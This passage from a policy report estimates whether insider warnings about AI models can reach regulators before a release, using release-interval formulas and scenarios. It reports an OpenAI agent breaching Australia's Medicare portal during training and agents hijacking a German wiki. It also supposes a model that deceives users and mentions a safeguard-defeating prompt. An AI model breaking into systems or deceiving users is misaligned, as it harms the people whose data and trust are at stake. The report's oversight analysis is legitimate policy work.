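California's investigation may have been the deciding factor in xAI's second change, but it cannot explain the first, which came five days before California announced anything. xAI was also under pressure elsewhere. Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an inquiry and that Malaysia and Indonesia had moved to block Grok. Both changes came before the European Commission opened its formal case, which *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes as covering the risks of adding Grok to X. Officials in Brussels had already threatened to act, though, and xAI may have hoped to avoid a case.

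As in the emergency cases in Europe, the evidence was already public. California's letter cited an analysis of 20,000 images from the week after Christmas, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. The Attorney General gave xAI five days to report what it was doing about the problem, but the main restriction was already in place.

Particle News cites early tests that cast doubt on whether the restrictions worked. xAI also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*), which left the feature available elsewhere.

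### Product features and new models

xAI changed what users could do with a model already on sale. Under this report's standard that counts as a restriction, and an insider who had warned about the image editor in December would have been glad of it. It is a different decision from holding back a more capable model, which is the one that matters for dangers like hacking ability. The table sorts the cases by that distinction.

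| Case | What changed | Was a new model held back? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, August 2024 | Training on some Europeans' posts stopped | No, Grok-2 came out five days later | Irish court application |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Corporate rules on safety | No | State reviews of its restructuring |
| xAI, January 2026 | Image generation and editing | No known delay | Publicity and several regulators |
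| OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 limited to a preview | Yes, for 13 days at most | Government request, no investigation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pre-training of a new base model | Training delayed by more than a month | Protection against theft |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra halted | Yes | Poor results in safety tests |

Investigations or threats of legal action contributed to the first three changes, none of which delayed a model. The three changes that did slow a more capable model had other stated causes. The cause is least certain for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI halted two days before the FTC confirmed its investigation. If OpenAI already knew about the investigation, its managers may have taken the test results more seriously, and they would have little reason to say so.

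A company can add two weeks of testing after a subpoena without outsiders noticing, so the public record probably misses some short delays. A long delay would be harder to hide. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after halting GPT-6.1 Astra, while the FTC and 42 states were still investigating and the European Commission was demanding answers.

Changing a feature also costs a company much less than delaying a flagship model, since a delay loses revenue and lets competitors catch up. xAI could answer the complaint directly by switching off one kind of image editing. Investigators mostly ask about products already on sale and past incidents, so holding back the next model would not settle their case. An insider is therefore more likely to get a quick result by warning about something the company can switch off, such as an image tool or a test environment's internet connection, than by warning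 that the whole model is too dangerous to release.

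## Working out whether a warning can arrive in time

If an authority needs a month to act on an insider's warning, the warning has slightly less than a 50% chance of changing OpenAI's next flagship release. If the authority needs two years, the warning has no chance, and OpenAI would release about thirteen flagships in the meantime. Both estimates assume that warnings are equally likely to arrive at any time between releases, which is generous because some problems appear only in the last weeks of testing. On most routes, officials spend longer checking whether the insider is right than on any other step.

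### The test and a simple estimate

Suppose an insider could know of a problem *W* days before a release, and spends *h* days deciding whether to report it. Officials then need *L* days, the response time, which is the sum of five steps: reporting, intake, verification, authorisation and effect. The warning can change the release it concerns only if

*h* + *L* ≤ *W*

Outsiders rarely know the warning window, *W*, for a particular model, but they can estimate it because they know roughly how often each developer releases models.

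Suppose a developer releases a flagship every *g* days, and a warning is equally likely to arrive on any day in between. A warning that arrives in the last *L* days before the next release comes too late. Those days make up a fraction *L*/*g* of the interval, so the chance of acting before the next release is

1 − *L*/*g* when *L* is less than *g*, and zero otherwise.

The same fraction gives the average number of releases that come out while officials respond. With a release every 60 days, a one-day response succeeds 98% of the time and a 30-day response succeeds half the time. A 105-day response always fails, because one release comes out in a quarter of cases and two in the rest, an average of 1.75. A 730-day response also always fails, and twelve or thirteen releases come out in that time.

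The table applies the formula to those four response times and to the median release intervals of OpenAI and Anthropic, using 70 days for Anthropic. Google's figure is the midpoint of only two intervals, so its column is much less reliable.

| Response time | *g* = 60 | OpenAI, *g* = 56 | Anthropic, *g* = 70 | Google, *g* = 164.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (the order against Fable 5) | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
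| 30 days (a full federal review) | 50% | 46% | 57% | 82% |
| 105 days (TikTok Lite, from opening to binding commitments) | 0%, 1.8 releases pass | 0%, 1.9 pass | 0%, 1.5 pass | 36% |
| 730 days (about an average SEC investigation) | 0%, 12.2 pass | 0%, 13.0 pass | 0%, 10.4 pass | 0%, 4.4 pass |

Real release intervals are uneven, which gives slow responses a slightly better chance. OpenAI's eight intervals since August 2025 ranged from four to about fourteen weeks and totaled 467 days. A 30-day response would have come before the next release for warnings that arrived on about 230 of those days, or 49%, close to the formula's 46%. A 56-day response would have been in time for warnings on about 17% of the days, compared with none under the formula, because three of the intervals were longer than 56 days.

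The formula also treats every response as equally long. Suppose instead that one warning in ten gets a one-day response and the other nine take 730 days. Almost 10% of the warnings then arrive in time, even though the average response takes 657 days. Cutting the slow responses to 365 days would not help any more warnings arrive in time, but giving two warnings in ten a one-day response would double the number that do. An agency's average investigation time is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is to an insider, who mostly needs to know how often it acts within a few weeks.

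### Warnings that come late in testing

Evaluators can object to a safeguard only after someone has built it, and developers often finish safeguards shortly before launch. OpenAI publicly declared GPT-6 Astra's safeguards adequate two days before it released the model. Problems that staff notice while using a model at work also tend to appear late.

The next table uses OpenAI's 56-day interval and compares three assumptions about when warnings arrive. The 14-day period is a guess because no developer publishes the dates of internal warnings.

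| Response time | Evenly over 56 days | Half evenly, half in the last 14 days | All in the last 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| 10 days | 82% | 55% | 29% |
| 30 days | 46% | 23% | 0% |

Clustering hardly matters for a one-day response, but it makes a big difference for a 10-day response, which would be very fast for almost any regulator.

Some warnings come earlier than the formula allows, since staff may have had up to 81 days to notice a problem with GPT-6.2 Astra. If warnings arrive evenly over those 81 days, a 30-day response succeeds 63% of the time. But a model changes a lot in that time, so an early warning is more likely to describe a problem that the developer later fixes.

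### Four warnings, day by day

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem 42 days before a planned launch, the same length of time that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its release. The evaluator spends a week raising the problem with managers and then, on day 0, decides to report it. The developer plans to launch on day 35.

The table follows the report along four routes, with a quick and a slow version of each. Figures in italics are assumptions, and the others come from past cases or official deadlines.

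| Route | Reporting | Intake | Verification | Authorisation | Effect | Total days | Compared with launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, quick | *5* | *7* | *37* | *7* | *1* | 57 | 22 days late |
| SEC, slow | *5* | *7* | 979 | 56 | *1* | 1,048 | 1,013 days late |
| EU AI Office, quick | *2* | *3* | *14* | *1* | *1* | 21 | 14 days early |
| EU AI Office, slow | *2* | 20 | *28* | 14 | *1* | 65 | 30 days late |
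| State, quick | *3* | *7* | *14* | *7* | *1* | 32 | 3 days early |
| State, slow | *3* | *7* | 76 | *7* | *1* | 94 | 59 days late |
| Federal reviewers, quick | *1* | *2* | 1 | *2* | *1* | 7 | 28 days early |
| Federal reviewers, slow | *1* | *2* | 78 | *2* | *1* | 84 | 49 days late |

In the SEC scenario, the developer has told investors that its model passed a safety test, but the evaluator has the failing result. A lawyer files the tip anonymously on day 5. In the quick version, the SEC works as fast as it did in the Tesla case, which took 51 days from the misleading tweet to the charge. The split of those 51 days between the three middle steps is a guess. The commissioners approve the case on day 56, and the company settles and corrects its statement the next day, 22 days after customers got the model.

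Even the quick version is optimistic, because a company can now have up to 56 days for its Wells response and the meeting that follows, and it would have to give up most of that time. The slow version uses the 34-month average for financial fraud and disclosure cases. In either version, the developer could probably correct its statement and keep selling the model.

On the EU route, the evaluator files a report with the AI Office on day 2, describing a way to make the model help with serious cyberattacks. In the slow version, the office takes its full 14 working days (up to 20 calendar days) to decide whether the matter is within its remit. It spends four weeks obtaining and testing the model, then gives the developer ten working days to reply. The restriction takes effect on day 65.

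In the quick version, officials recognise the danger within three days, confirm it in two weeks and skip the developer's reply because the matter is urgent. They restrict the model on day 21, two weeks before launch. But the Commission has never used this power. The slow version's four weeks may also be too short, since the office's evaluation unit is small. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

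For a state case, suppose the evaluator can show that managers skipped a review that the developer's published safety framework requires. The evaluator reports this to California's attorney general on day 3. SB 53 sets no deadline for the state to act, so the slow version assumes 76 days, the upper estimate of the time California took to sue OpenAI after announcing its investigation. A temporary order takes another week, and the developer has to comply on day 94.

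The quick version assumes that lawyers can see the violation by comparing two documents, which helps them prepare an emergency case in two weeks. It also assumes that a judge rules a week later, three days before the launch. The state would probably have to base its request on consumer-protection or nuisance law, since SB 53's stated remedy is a penalty, and a judge may not accept a skipped review as a reason to stop a launch. In New York, if the financial services department took four days to hand the case to the attorney general, the ruling would come after the launch.

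The federal scenario assumes that reviewers already have the model. The evaluator sends them a prompt that defeats the model's hacking safeguards, with logs and instructions for repeating the test. The report reaches the right person on day 3, and the reviewer confirms the flaw on day 4. On day 6, officials agree to ask the developer to hold the launch, with an export-control letter as the alternative, and the developer agrees on day 7. If the fix takes 18 days, the same time the controls on Fable 5 lasted, the developer finishes on day 25 and can still launch on time.

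That result depends heavily on the kind of problem. In the slow version, the evaluator reports that the model deceives its users during long tasks on the company's network. The reviewers need 78 days to assess the report, as long as METR needed at Anthropic, and finish long after the launch.

Verification is the longest step in seven of the eight versions. It takes 93% of the time in the slow SEC and federal versions, and 43% in the slow EU version, where official waiting periods also take several weeks. The exception is the quick federal version, where verification is shorter because the reviewers can repeat the test themselves.

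Across all launches, if warnings arrive evenly over OpenAI's 56-day interval, the formula gives the federal reviewers an 88% chance of responding in time in their quick version, the AI Office 63% and a state 43%. The chance is zero for the SEC, whose quick response of 57 days is a day longer than the interval, and for all four slow versions.

### The Medicare breach and the delay before officials heard

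The scenarios start when an insider decides to report, but officials can lose much more time before that. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI was training the model, which lacked the safeguards on the company's public products.

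Documents released to the Australian parliament in November make this delay unusually easy to measure. The dates below are in Australian time. They come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except the last, which comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | – |
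| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 |
| September 11 | Staff read the email | 1 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 4 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials know | 4 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 3 |

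The government therefore heard nothing for 83 days, or 84 counting from June 18, the date in the United States. This is longer than OpenAI's median release interval, and the company released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in that time.

An insider could have done little about the first 54 days, because OpenAI apparently found the breach only when it reviewed billions of earlier training and test runs. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation who said OpenAI also missed that attack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

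Over the next 29 days, people at OpenAI did know about the breach. According to Bot Mutiny, the company wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and did not mention the breach, the minister said.

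If a member of the security team had told Services Australia on August 12, and the agency had handled the warning as it handled OpenAI's email, staff would have confirmed the vulnerability by August 17. The prime minister's office would have known by August 21, 13 days before Astra's launch. Australian officials may have had no legal way to delay the launch, and no public evidence connects the experimental model with Astra. But the Australians could have told American officials that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government system, which seems relevant to whether the company could safely release a model even better at hacking.

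Nolan (2026) reports another incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and says that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks before the public did. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story. The company then said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

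Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*), and Information Age expects legislation in 2027. A duty to report within a few days of discovery would have removed most of the 29-day delay, but none of the 54 days before it. The duty would also have to cover incidents during training. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under European law but that future incidents may not be.

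The Australian government handled the warning fairly quickly, but routine delays still added up. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday in an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it on Friday afternoon and began validating the flaw on Monday. If federal reviewers in the United States took nine days to get a warning to the right official, instead of the assumed two, the quick federal response would take 14 days. The developer would then finish its 18-day fix on day 32, three days before launch.

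### Evidence that officials can check quickly

Services Australia's staff confirmed the vulnerability about a day after they started checking OpenAI's report. The emailed report named the affected page and described how the model got in. An insider can also speed up verification by giving officials a specific claim and a way to test it.

A useful report would include:

- the exact model version, the prompt or task, the settings, and how many attempts produced the behaviour;
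- the result the company itself counts as a pass, and any public promise the behaviour contradicts;
- results from the same test on other models already on sale, if the insider can get them lawfully;
- the titles and dates of the internal records that would confirm the claim, and who holds them;
- the planned launch date, and whether the company intends to change the model before then.

The comparison with other models would have helped in June, when experts disagreed about whether Amazon's method got anything out of Fable 5 that weaker models would not provide. Precise instructions also let officials repeat the test on the final version, which may differ from the one the insider saw. The titles of records would let an FTC or state lawyer send a short, specific demand, so the insider may not need to copy any confidential files. Anyone thinking of copying them should ask a lawyer first.

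Preparation uses up part of the warning window, so it has to save more time than it takes. In the quick SEC case, suppose the evaluator spends five extra days organising the evidence, and this cuts verification from 37 days to 14. The total response, including the extra preparation, falls from 57 days to 39, which is still four days late. If the evaluator had not already spent a week deciding whether to report, it would have had 42 days, and the SEC would have acted three days before launch.

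Preparation is easiest before anything goes wrong. An employee who already has a lawyer's number and knows which office handles which danger can report a problem within a day or two of finding it. Most of the useful information about the model is also easiest to record during the test, when the evaluator has the settings on screen and a legitimate reason to write them down.

An insider should also not rely on one message. A phone call to confirm that somebody has read the report might have saved a day in Canberra, and more in an office where staff check the inbox less often. Some reporting routes can be used at the same time. Filing with the SEC does not stop an employee from contacting the AI Office, but the employee needs to check the legal protections for each report separately, and officials may take longer if each agency assumes that the other will act.

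### Speed and error

Faster checks miss more real dangers and raise more false alarms, but slower checks may finish after the release. A simple example shows this tradeoff. All its numbers are assumptions except OpenAI's 56-day release interval.

Suppose an office receives 100 warnings, and 10 of them describe a danger real enough to justify holding back a model. With a quick check, the office responds in 7 days, recognises 8 of the 10 dangers, and wrongly confirms 18 of the other 90 warnings. With a fuller check it responds in 21 days, and with a thorough one in 63 days. The warnings arrive evenly over the time between releases.

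| Response time | Dangers recognised, out of 10 | Dangers stopped before release | Dangers missed or recognised too late | False alarms, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 18 |
| 21 days | 9 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 9 |
| 63 days | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The thorough check is the most accurate, but it stops no dangers before release. Shortening the check from 63 days to 21 stops 5.6 more dangers and adds 7 false alarms. This is worth doing if a missed danger is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm, which seems likely for a model that could help attack a power grid. Shortening it from 21 days to 7 stops only 1.4 more dangers and adds 9 false alarms, so it is worth doing only if a missed danger is at least 6.5 times as harmful.

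How quickly officials should act depends on what can go wrong. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, officials should accept many false alarms to avoid one serious mistake, because nobody can undo the release. They can take longer over an exaggerated claim in an advertisement, because the company can correct it later.

The answer also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A developer that postpones a launch by two weeks loses some revenue, but shutting down a model already in use can disrupt millions of customers, as happened with Fable 5. Of the 26 models that officials hold back after the quick check, 18 are harmless, so indefinite holds would be hard to defend. Officials could instead hold models for 14 days after the quick check and run the fuller check in that time. If the fuller check cleared nine of the 18 harmless models, their developers would lose two weeks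 each.

Repeated false alarms may also lead officials and developers to stop taking warnings seriously. An insider whose first report turns out to be wrong will find it harder to persuade anyone the second time. Insiders therefore have reason to state how sure they are and what they have not tested, even if a more dramatic report might get attention sooner.

Officials can also confirm a fact quickly and still misjudge what it means. Services Australia established within days that the Medicare portal had a vulnerability. Bot Mutiny reports that the news site The Record examined archived copies of the portal and found that the portal's own code sent visitors' queries to a service that needed no login. The site may therefore have allowed some of what the agent did, although OpenAI later said the agent had also run commands and retrieved credentials. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's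 National Cyber Security Centre, said it was "still unclear" whether the incident counted as a hack.
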